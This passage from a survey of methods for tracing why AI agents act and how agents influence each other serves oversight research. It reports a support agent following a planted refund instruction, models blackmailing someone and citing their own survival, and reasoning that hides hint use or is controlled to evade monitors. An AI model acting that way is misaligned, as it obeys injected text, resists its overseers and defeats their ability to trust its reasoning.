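To measure accuracy, five people marked the sentences most likely to have driven each action, and the researchers kept the sentences that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. Those percentages are consistent with 15 and 13 hits out of 16, so the methods may differ by only two hits. The comparison covers only the second stage, after the method has chosen the component. The five people were also judging which causes looked plausible, and most of the cases were written to contain an obvious one.

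### A larger test

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the first stage on 1,349 transcripts from existing safety benchmarks. A language model labelled the main cause of each action, with automatic checks and human review. The table gives the share of transcripts in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| What the agent did | Transcripts | Likelihood gain | Leave-one-out |
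|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Took an unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refused for safety reasons | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

The high accuracy on eight cases did not hold in later tests, especially for the unsafe actions and refusals that a safety investigation would examine. Even the 62% is inflated by 117 ordinary tasks in which the agent acted directly after the user's instruction. Those tasks had almost no other candidate causes, so both methods got every one right. Where at least one step separated the cause from the action, likelihood gain found the cause in 47% of ordinary tasks and leave-one-out in 12%. Leave-one-out probably does so badly there because the agent's later steps repeat the request, so deleting the original changes little.

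Both methods rank causes of an action as a whole, although an action can have several correct explanations. If an airline agent cancels a reservation, for example, the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while an earlier message explains which reservation number it used. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore have the supervisor state the question, and they built a benchmark of 1,396 such questions. Chen and colleagues concede that some of their transcripts allow other plausible explanations, so some answers marked wrong in their test may be good answers to a different question.

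### When the agent restates its sources

Agents often summarise what they have read and then work from the summary. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the consequences with another airline conversation. In turn 28, the agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. It had worked this out in turn 24 from the customer's health reason for cancelling, given in turn 23, and an insurance entry in a booking record that a tool had returned in turn 9. Ordinary attribution for the claim in turn 28 gives the highest score to turn 27, a tool result that confirms the cancellation. That result doesn't mention insurance, so a supervisor could not use it to check the claim.

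Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. By turn 28, the agent can copy the conclusion from its own earlier text and barely needs the original sources. Deleting one of them at that point may change nothing, just as deleting report A changed nothing while B remained. A low score for the original then correctly measures its direct effect, but a supervisor usually wants to know where the claim came from.

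Tokengeist, their system, repeats the attribution each time it reaches a restatement. It builds a graph with one node per turn and arrows from later turns to the earlier ones they drew on:

1. Start from the words to be explained, score all the earlier turns with any attribution method, and keep the top three.
2. If one of these comes from the user or the developer's instructions, stop there.
3. If it is a tool result, follow a fixed link to the turn in which the agent called the tool, and look for the sources of what the agent typed into the call.
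4. If it is the agent's own text, return to step 1 and explain that turn.

The search goes at most eight links deep. Tokengeist then removes any link whose score is less than 85% of the strongest link's score from the same turn.

The test set contains 3,970 passages from 685 conversations between users and tool-using agents. In the longer conversations, the chain from a passage to its furthest source averages about seven links. OpenAI's GPT models chose the passages and built the reference graphs. The researchers reviewed the graphs for 100 passages. They also settled by hand the 1.1% of passages for which no two models' graphs closely matched.

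The most informative measure is source recall, the share of original sources that a method reaches. When the researchers based the basic scores on attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word, repetition raised source recall from 11–38% to 82–94% across four small open-weight models and both halves of the test set. With Llama-3.1-8B, repetition also raised the F1 score for links, which penalises both missing and spurious ones, from 39.5 to 72.1 on the shorter conversations and from 20.3 to 52.5 on the longer ones.

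The fixed link from a tool result to its call explains little of the gain in recall. By itself it added at most 4 percentage points on the longer conversations, where the full search added 33 to 71. When the researchers replaced attention with a simple comparison of text similarity, source recall on the longer conversations still rose from 40% to 77%, although the F1 score for links reached only 14.7. Text similarity doesn't measure what the agent relied on, so the reference graphs mostly record where information appeared earlier. This is useful for checking a claim but is weaker evidence about what influenced the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with an annotation standard, "not with the model's internal causal graph".

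The procedure also becomes less specific as it goes back. The first step explains the chosen words, but every later step explains a whole turn. If turn 24 had also dealt with a seat change, the search could have returned the sources for that as well.

None of the conversations involved several agents. If another agent had worked out the insurance question and sent its conclusion, which the transcript then recorded as a user's message, the supervisor could trace the decision back only to that message and would need the sender's transcript to go further.

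Tokengeist can still use ContextCite for the scores in step 1. On the shorter conversations, its F1 scores for links were 65 to 67, compared with 66 to 73 for attention. But on the longer conversations it took 70 seconds per passage, compared with about one second for attention. Cohen-Wang and others have since developed AT2, which learns from deletion experiments how to weight the different parts of a model's attention and then needs no new deletions for each question. Tang and colleagues also tested AT2, and with some models it beat plain attention on the longer conversations.

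### Rerunning the agent

Some methods treat the model as a black box and run the agent again under changed conditions. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses sampled Shapley values to score how much each tool contributes to an answer. It runs the agent with different subsets of its tools and measures how similar each answer is to the one the agent gave with all of them. With GPT-4o-mini and eight tools, this takes about 130 runs per prompt. Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, the expected tool still ranked first for six of seven prompts.

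These were easy single-turn cases, such as a sum that calls for a calculator. The method samples half of all subsets of the tools, so the number of runs roughly doubles with each extra tool and would reach about 524,000 for 20 tools. The scores show whether having a tool mattered, but not which part of its output did.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of a finished run and lets the agent continue from there. In its example, a support agent reads a planted instruction to issue a full refund, decides to comply, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The call that issued the refund carried out a decision made one step earlier, so identifying the call as the cause would not help fix the problem. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), the method also uses Shapley values to detect steps that duplicate each other or work only in combination.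 Because later steps can change, a replay includes the indirect effects that Tokengeist has to reconstruct from the text. A replay also needs a safe copy of the environment so that it does not issue a real refund again.

### Asking the agent why

Reading the agent's stated reasons takes much less compute. *TRACE* (2026) gives a language model an agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs, and a description of how the result differed from what the user expected. In a single call, the model works backwards to the earliest step that doesn't fit. The method relies mainly on the chain of thought because agents often name their sources there, for example "According to the KB" (knowledge base).

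This works only if the reasoning names what actually mattered. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways it can fail to do so, each of which needs a different test:

| How the reasoning misleads | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
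| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification for it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words do not describe how it gets there | Cut or alter the reasoning, and check whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether performance falls |

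*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of planted hint, over 41,832 runs. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought, but far less often in their visible answers. A supervisor who reads only the agents' messages would miss many of these acknowledgements. The 87.5% figure may be too high, because a keyword search can count cases where a model noticed the hint but didn't admit following it.

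*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines how a hint can change a model's answer when the reasoning never mentions it. The researchers gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they picked a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted longer and longer portions of that reasoning into the same question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as they included more of the reasoning. A search for one decisive sentence would fail here, because the hint influenced many small choices throughout the reasoning. For example, the model reconsidered less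 often, writing "Wait" 30% less when it had seen the hint.

A model can also state a reason that has little effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone over an affair, apparently to protect itself. Four open-weight models wrote sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers deleted these sentences and had the model continue. Models often bring a deleted idea back a few lines later, so the researchers repeated the deletion until the idea stayed out. Self-preservation was the easiest idea to remove, and removing it barely changed the outcomes, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

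The sentence about survival is therefore weak evidence of the model's motive. The experiment does not rule out self-preservation, though, because the scenario still gave the model a reason to protect itself, and that reason could affect its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail hardly changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. Experiments that rely on handwritten edits may therefore understate how much a chain of thought matters.

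Agents tend to carry out the decisions they announce. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared each stated decision with the move that followed. When the agents put the decision on a labelled line, it differed from the move in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases across three models. When a program guessed the decision from free text instead, the measured mismatch was 22% and 26% for two of the models. The program often guessed wrong because the agents mentioned several possible moves before choosing, so much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from the program's errors.

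The link between the reasoning and the decision was weaker. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning, stated a rule under which it should raise with anything above about 22%, and then called because the hand was only of "marginal strength". Such lapses made up a third of its classifiable errors, and 99.5% of them were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, the lapses fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors. In these cases, a supervisor reading Haiku's transcript would see its actual decision alongside a stated rule that did not produce it.

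Stated reasons can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Davies and Bearman report that the study covered 18 frontier models. If the purchasing agent explains that it cancelled because 70 degrees exceeds the part's limit of 60, an observer can guess what it would do at 62 degrees. C's Shapley value did not reveal this. An explanation can pass this test without identifying the message that influenced the agent, since two messages may support the same prediction.

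Most of these experiments used small, older or open-weight models, and results for the newest models are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's internal tests still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that its reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's. OpenAI also found Astra substantially better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Google DeepMind found no such improvement in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for length. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to hide anything, but a supervisor has less reason to assume that a source missing from the reasoning played no role.

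### What each method needs from the model

| Method | What it needs | On a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gain, drop and hold, ContextCite | The probability of a given piece of text | Only with an open-weight stand-in, or by counting decisions over many runs |
| Tokengeist with attention | The weights of some model that can read the transcript | Works with an open-weight stand-in |
| AgentSHAP | Reruns with some tools removed | Works |
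| Replay from a chosen step | Reruns and a safe copy of the environment | Works if the operator can restart the agent midway |
| Reading the agent's reasons | The chain of thought | Limited to what the developer returns |

Attribution through a model's internal features is more demanding still, because it needs the weights of the model that acted.

Tang and colleagues used a stand-in, an open-weight model that reads another model's transcript, for all their main results on the longer conversations, which GPT-4.1 had produced. Liu and colleagues used three stand-ins with only 2 to 3 billion parameters each, also on GPT-4.1's transcripts. Each small model measures how strongly every word in the transcript affects its preference between the action taken and an alternative, such as going ahead without that reservation number. It also gives more weight to words related to the supervisor's question.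 If the three models disagree about the source, another language model picks from their shortlists. This method identified the labelled source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that the researchers asked directly. Newer models had already overtaken Sonnet 4.6 by then, so the lead may not last.

Where an open-weight model had produced the transcript, Liu and colleagues could compare the stand-ins with the acting model. Some stand-ins matched the labels better than the acting model did. This is encouraging for tracing where a detail such as a reservation number came from, but it also suggests that the labels, like Tokengeist's reference graphs, measure how well a method finds the origin of information more than how well it finds what the acting model relied on. Liu and colleagues state that their traces do not establish causes inside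 the acting model.

To make a causal claim about a closed agent, a supervisor has to run that agent again. A stand-in model can reduce the number of runs needed by narrowing down which messages to test. If it picks three candidates from twenty messages, the supervisor has only eight subsets to test, which takes 800 runs at 100 runs each. The supervisor should also add any message that repeats a candidate to the test set, since duplicates hide each other's effect.

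## Measuring how much agents in a group influence each other

Attribution within one transcript can trace an agent's behavior back only to the messages it received. Someone supervising a group also wants to know which agents' messages change what the others do, and whether those changes help. Some researchers predict agents' actions from the messages they received, which requires only the logs. Others remove agents or edit their messages and run the group again, which takes more compute but gives better evidence of what caused the behavior.

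### Predicting actions from messages

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SwarmBench, a set of five cooperative games on a grid. Each agent sees only the 5×5 block of squares around it and can broadcast an anonymous message of up to 120 characters to the agents in view. The researchers ran each of the 13 models, all since superseded, five times on each game.

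| Game | What the agents must do | Best average score | Strongest correlate of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Corner a faster prey | 9.6 (o4-mini) | Share of digits in messages |
| Synchronization | Switch a two-way state in unison | 12.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Average message length |
| Foraging | Carry food to a nest | 5.8 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Distance moved |
| Flocking | Move as a group | 9.4 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Agents pushing one another along |
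| Transport | Push a heavy obstacle out of an exit | 0.7 (DeepSeek-R1) | Agents pushing one another along |

Ruan and colleagues compared how much agents' observations and the messages they received helped predict their next actions. They converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each agent's next action from the embeddings. To calculate permutation importance, they shuffled either the observations or the messages and recorded how far the forest's F1 score fell. In several of the games, shuffling the messages often lowered the score more than shuffling the observations did. They plot these results without stating the numbers, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

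Messages that predicted actions well did not reliably go with better group results. Across the five games, message content correlated only weakly with the final score, while physical measures such as how far agents moved correlated more strongly. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the agents coordinated mainly by watching each other. The results in the table seem more mixed, since a feature of the messages was the strongest single correlate in two of the games. Digits in messages are probably coordinates, which would help agents surround prey. But these correlations pool runs from 13 models, and a stronger model may both write more coordinates and play better for other reasons.

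An example from Transport shows how a message could influence an agent without helping the group. Several agents announce that they are moving to the squares below an obstacle to push it left. Under the game's rules, an agent can push an object left only from the object's right side, so the plan cannot work as described. An agent that receives these messages cites them in its reasoning and joins in.

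Even in this example, it is unclear how much the messages changed the agent's move. The agent had chosen "up" in every earlier round listed in its prompt, and it chose "up" again. The random forest did not have this history as an input, so the messages could have substituted for it. Neighbouring agents also see many of the same squares. An obstacle might lead one agent to write about it and another to walk towards it, and the message would then predict the walk well even if the second agent ignored the message. The encoder may also cause the analysis to overstate the messages' influence, because it was built for sentences and may lose much of the information in a grid of symbols.

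The example also includes a possible data problem. One of the messages listed as received is identical to the message the agent itself sent that round, which announced the move it then made. This may only be a quirk of how the prompt was logged, but if the forest's training data contained similar entries, the forest could have predicted some actions directly from the agents' own announcements.

An experimenter could settle the question by deleting or replacing the messages in a logged prompt and rerunning the agent. SwarmBench saves the full prompt for every decision, so anyone with access to the same model could do this. To find out whether messages help the group, the experimenter would have to rerun whole games with scrambled messages, because one different move changes what every nearby agent sees next.

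### Whose answers a central model uses

Permutation importance is more informative when the predictive model also makes the decision. Patel, Dorbala and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-LLM QA with Embodied Exploration*, had three GPT-4-turbo agents explore a simulated house separately and then answer questions such as whether there was a lamp in the bedroom. A central model received the room, the object and the three answers, and gave the final yes or no. In the largest house, the best version of this model was right 88% of the time, compared with 42% for a majority vote and 43% for a debate among the agents. The central model had an advantage because it had trained on correct answers about the same house.

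Patel and colleagues tested how much the central model relied on each of four agents, each with a list of objects from a different room. They trained a decision tree on questions about one room at a time and shuffled each agent's answers in turn. On dining-room questions, shuffling the dining-room agent's answers lowered accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, the same drop as for the kitchen and office agents. Shuffling the bedroom agent's answers lowered it by 17.5 points. The dining-room agent had answered "No" to 549 of 600 questions, and Patel and colleagues infer that the tree had learned to rely on it less.

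That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. All the scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which is consistent with about eight test questions in each of the five trials. The gap between the dining-room and bedroom agents could therefore be a difference of only two questions.

A high score also doesn't mean that the central model accepts an agent's answers as correct. In a separate test, Patel and colleagues reversed every answer from one of the three exploring agents. The best central model's accuracy stayed the same in all four houses tested, because decision trees can use reliably wrong answers as easily as reliably right ones. Permutation importance would therefore give the same score to an agent that answers honestly and one that always reverses its answers. In the largest house, the central model's final answers matched each agent's only 38% of the time.

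### Removing or replacing an agent

Experimenters can also change the group and measure how well it performs. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a cooperative game in which the agents are the players and the group's success rate is the payoff. To score an agent, the supervisor must first choose which outcome to measure, which combinations of agents to test, and what to replace the agent with.

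Lu and colleagues tested these choices on crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, office work, document research and programming. Four or five specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4, worked on each kind of task. The agents worked alone, exchanged findings as equals, reported to an orchestrator that assigned the work, or both exchanged findings and reported to an orchestrator.

The researchers tried four ways of changing an agent: removing it, asking a language model to estimate the result of removing it, running it on a different model, and giving it an improved prompt. The table gives results for the crafting tasks. Evenness runs from 0, when one agent gets all the credit or blame, to 1, when every agent gets the same amount.

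| Change to the agent | Evenness of Shapley scores with an orchestrator | Tokens used, averaged over the four arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0.58 | 2.2 million |
| Ask a model to imagine its removal | 0.42 | 0.4 million |
| Run it on GPT-OSS-120B | 0.93 | 1.5 million |
| Improve its prompt | 0.81 | 8.1 million |

Measuring influence by removing an agent concentrates the scores on roles such as the orchestrator, because the whole system can stop working without one. Replacing the agent's model instead keeps every role filled and spreads the scores far more evenly, so an agent can seem essential under the first method but not the second.

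Asking a model to imagine the removal takes little compute but is unreliable. On the crafting tasks, the model's predictions disagreed with real runs in 30–52% of cases, mostly because it expected success where the reduced group failed. Lu and colleagues tested four judge models on four arrangements of agents. In 14 of the 16 combinations, the judges' estimates fitted the real success rates worse than guessing the average every time would have. The judges ranked the reduced groups fairly well when all communication went through an orchestrator, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. When the workers could also talk to each other, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.14. Neither a stronger judge nor standard ways of improving a judge's answers reliably helped.

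This is a reason for caution about any method that replaces reruns with a model's reading of the transcript, but it does not refute them all. Lu and colleagues' judges had to predict whether a group that never ran would have succeeded, while Jiang and colleagues asked a model only which pieces of content depended on which others.

#### When leave-one-out is enough

Leave-one-out and Shapley values often put agents in a similar order. Their rank correlation averaged 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how Lu and colleagues changed the agents. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley values. The agreement was strongest where one agent was indispensable, such as the only agent that could edit code in the programming tasks. Both methods easily identify such an agent. When the researchers kept the indispensable agent in every combination and ranked only the others, the correlation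 fell by 0.11 on average.

On the office tasks, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50. Two of the five agents had the same job, handling customer records and email, so leave-one-out assigned them little credit, just as it assigned little to the duplicate failure reports in the cancelled order.

Methods can rank agents differently without leading to worse choices about which agent to change. When Lu and colleagues changed agents one after another in the order each method gave, success rates differed little between methods, including on the office tasks. Leave-one-out is therefore a reasonable first test for a supervisor who wants to improve a group and knows that its agents have different jobs. A supervisor investigating responsibility for a bad outcome should first check for agents that duplicate each other.

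The choice of intervention mattered more than the choice between leave-one-out and Shapley values. Lu and colleagues compared ways of picking one agent whose prompt to improve. When they picked the agent by testing improved prompts, average success across the four kinds of task was 48.0% with leave-one-out and 49.1% with Shapley values. When they picked it by the effect of removing agents, success was 44.2%, possibly because an agent that the group needs may already have a good prompt.

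#### An agent can help one outcome and harm another

Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a group of agents that imitates a hospital team consultation. They replaced the model behind each agent with Qwen 3.5 (27B) and measured diagnostic accuracy and performance on medical ethics questions. The ranking of agents by their effect on accuracy was almost the reverse of the ranking by their effect on ethics scores. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain for any agent. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by 0.01.

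Giving new models to the specialist, the agent that assigns cases and the agent that reviews reasoning raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points, while accuracy held steady. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. A supervisor who knew only that the specialist's original model hurt the ethics score might have removed the specialist and lowered the score further.

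These experiments do not isolate the effect of communication. In the programming tasks, only one agent can edit the solution and only one can run it. Removing either agent takes away its tools as well as its messages, so its score is weak evidence of how much its messages influenced the other agents.

### Editing the messages in a debate

To isolate a message's effect, an experimenter has to keep the sender in place and change only what the receiver reads. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) sets out four conditions for agents that exchange internal numbers, and the same conditions work for text:

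| What the receiver gets instead of the real message | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The effect of receiving the message at all |
| A message written for another case | The effect of content specific to this case |
| A message the receiver wrote itself | The value of having a separate sender |

The fourth condition is the real message. Comparing it with another case's message matters because irrelevant text can also change answers. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models in which one writes background knowledge and the other, the receiver, answers a multiple-choice question. They calculated how many more questions a perfect chooser could get right than the receiver alone, by picking from the receiver's answers with and without help. They then replaced the help with a message for a different question, or reordered the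 answer options, and adjusted the sample so that these controls changed as many answers as the real messages did. The controls reproduced a median of 76% of the perfect chooser's gain.

Much of that apparent benefit therefore came from having several different answers to choose from, and no real receiver can always pick the correct one. Real text messages still tended to produce more correct answers than the matched controls, so their content contributed some of the benefit.

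Most messages made little difference to the receiver's answer. In four settings where text messages improved accuracy, Li and colleagues decided whether to skip each message based on how confident the receiver was before reading it. They skipped 59–80% of messages on new questions and kept an estimated 76–95% of the accuracy gain. Jaques and colleagues had earlier found that influence was similarly uneven among agents that communicated in invented codes.

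#### Changes that would have happened anyway

An agent may also change its answer because someone asks again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five GPT-4o agents answer exam questions and selected the questions on which the agents disagreed. Each agent then answered those questions again under three conditions: with no messages, with the others' answers, or with the others' answers and reasoning. The agents changed 37% of their answers with no messages, 47% after seeing the other answers, and 51% after seeing the reasoning too.

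In over half of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing other agents' answers, it also changed its answer when it saw nothing, though not always to the same one. A supervisor who counted every such change as influence would greatly overestimate it. Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the agent kept its answer without messages. In 29% of these, the agent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the group's answers. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

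Even without messages from other agents, models change some of their answers, and this baseline rate varies with the model and the wording of the instructions. On the same exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without messages and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In another test, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. The no-message condition therefore has to use the same instructions as the condition with messages.

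A message's effect also depends on what the other agents wrote. Hao and colleagues gave an agent four constructed answers and varied how many were correct. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when none were correct, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one therefore raised accuracy by about 8, 47 or 28 percentage points, depending on how many of the other three were correct. A single influence score for a sender would hide these differences.

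#### Which part of the message matters

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) edited messages in debates among three copies of the same model. They used three open-weight models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters and 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. They measured the receiver's log-odds of choosing the other agent's answer over its own earlier one.

On Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer raised these log-odds by 0.59 compared with no message, and the reasoning without the final answer line raised them by 1.31. For a receiver that started at even odds between the two answers, these increases would raise the probability of choosing the other agent's answer to 64% and 79%. The effect of the full message was the sum of these two effects on Qwen, but it was larger than the sum on Llama-3.1-8B and smaller on Gemma-4-E4B.

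Batra and colleagues also kept the text the same and changed what the receiver was told about it:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the text as the receiver's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Move the text within the prompt | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Describe the sender's record as strong instead of poor | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Describe the sender as a professor instead of a member of the public | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

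A log that keeps the wording of messages but not their labels would omit something that strongly affects the receiver. For example, if software summarises another agent's findings and inserts them as the receiver's own notes, the receiver could give those findings more weight.

The reasoning an agent writes after receiving messages may not show what changed its answer. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents after they had read the messages but before they wrote any reasoning, and made them answer immediately. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answers, 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 22% in a control condition where agents reconsidered without messages. The gap was smaller for Llama agents (52% compared with 35%). In many cases, the messages had already changed the agent's answer before it wrote its reasoning.

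#### Agreement in words and in answers

Agents can also express agreement without changing position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 opinion questions using models that included the GPT-5.6 family. When the instructions asked for a friendly tone, 71–96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10–19% when they asked for a hostile tone. Yet in 92–97% of comparisons, the agent chose the same option in its last turn as at the start.

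The messages still had a smaller effect, which was not visible in the options the agents chose. Qian measured how strongly two open-weight models endorsed their own earlier positions after reading either a peer's argument or filler of the same length. After a peer's objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while the other model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating. These agents held their positions much more firmly than Hao and colleagues' did, but the studies used different models, and exam questions have correct answers that an argument can reveal.

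#### What influence does to the group's judgment

Influence between agents can make a group more unanimous without making it more accurate. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 46% when agents shared answers and reasoning, compared with 42% when they reconsidered alone. But the majority vote across all questions was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, and sharing used 57% more tokens. Patel and colleagues found debate slightly less accurate than voting in six of eight houses, and reported that mistaken agents swayed some that had been correct.

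Batra and colleagues measured how much independent evidence remains after a debate. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, which is three if their errors are unrelated and one if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. After three rounds, the share of questions with unanimous wrong answers was already 3 to 7 percentage points higher with debate than when agents reconsidered alone.

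A supervisor who sees three agents agree should check what each one answered before it read the others' answers, because two of them may have adopted the third's mistake, even if each gives a separate argument for it in its final message.

### Effects that build up over many messages

Agents with different interests may have reasons to ignore or mislead each other. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested messages in repeated games where two agents each choose A or B and their payoffs depend on both choices. The games include the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before choosing, each agent could send one non-binding sentence. These games are much simpler than negotiating over a table or a bike, but in both cases agents must decide whether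 to act on another party's stated intentions.

Across four open-weight models and 19,200 ten-round games, agents switched actions between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and 74 for Granite 3.3 8B, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B. Without messages, Qwen and Granite alternated between A and B almost every round, even in games where sticking to A paid better. Part of the large effect in these two models may therefore come from messages interrupting this unusual alternation.

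Lorè and colleagues then replayed decisions from the games with messages, keeping the history fixed and changing only the latest message. The table gives the reduction in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with deleting that message. Negative numbers mean more switching.

| Latest message | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
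| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Qwen, the content clearly mattered, since the real message reduced switching by 21 points more than unrelated text in the same format. For Falcon, plain unrelated text reduced switching about as much as the real message. For Granite, the partner's message had almost no effect compared with silence, but it reduced switching by 10 points compared with unrelated text in the same format. An experimenter who made only one of these comparisons could conclude that Granite ignored its partner or that it relied on the message, depending on which comparison they chose.

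The effect of the same message also depended on what the partner had just done. Lorè and colleagues compared a standard message about mutual benefit with one that put the sender's own interests first. For Gemma, the choice of message shifted expected switching by 12 points if the partner had just played A, and by 24 points in the opposite direction if it had just played B.

Deleting only the latest message also fails to capture most of communication's effect over a whole game. Granite's switching fell by 74 points when agents could talk throughout, but hardly changed when the researchers removed only the last message. The figures are not directly comparable, because the replays started from games where communication had already made switching rare. Lorè and colleagues suggest that Granite's behaviour depended on earlier messages, the history those messages had produced, or the agent's own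 announcements. To measure such influence, a supervisor would have to remove messages from the start and let both agents play the whole game again.

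## Finding the message where a task went wrong

When a group of agents fails at a task, the supervisor usually wants to know which agent made the mistake and in which message. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. Changing each message in turn and rerunning the conversation would take a lot of compute, so most methods give a language model the log and ask it to find the mistake. People can read the same logs and mark where they think the task went wrong, and researchers can score the model against those marks.

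### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark of this kind, Who&When. It uses 184 logs of failed attempts to answer questions that require web research or work with files. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the logs come from CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team of agents for each question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team of five specialists. CaptainAgent's logs have at most 10 steps (a step is one agent's turn), while Magentic-One's have up to 130.

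Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the agent most responsible, the step where it made the decisive error and the reason, and noted any doubts. They discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed, then checked one another's labels. This took about 84 hours in total. Sometimes an expert had to visit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

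Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, usually GPT-4o, to find the error in three ways:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then splits that half again, until one step is left.

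The table shows how often each method was right when the model did not have the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One | Exact step, CaptainAgent | Exact step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| All at once | 51% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 33% | 15% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 36% | 17% | 7% |

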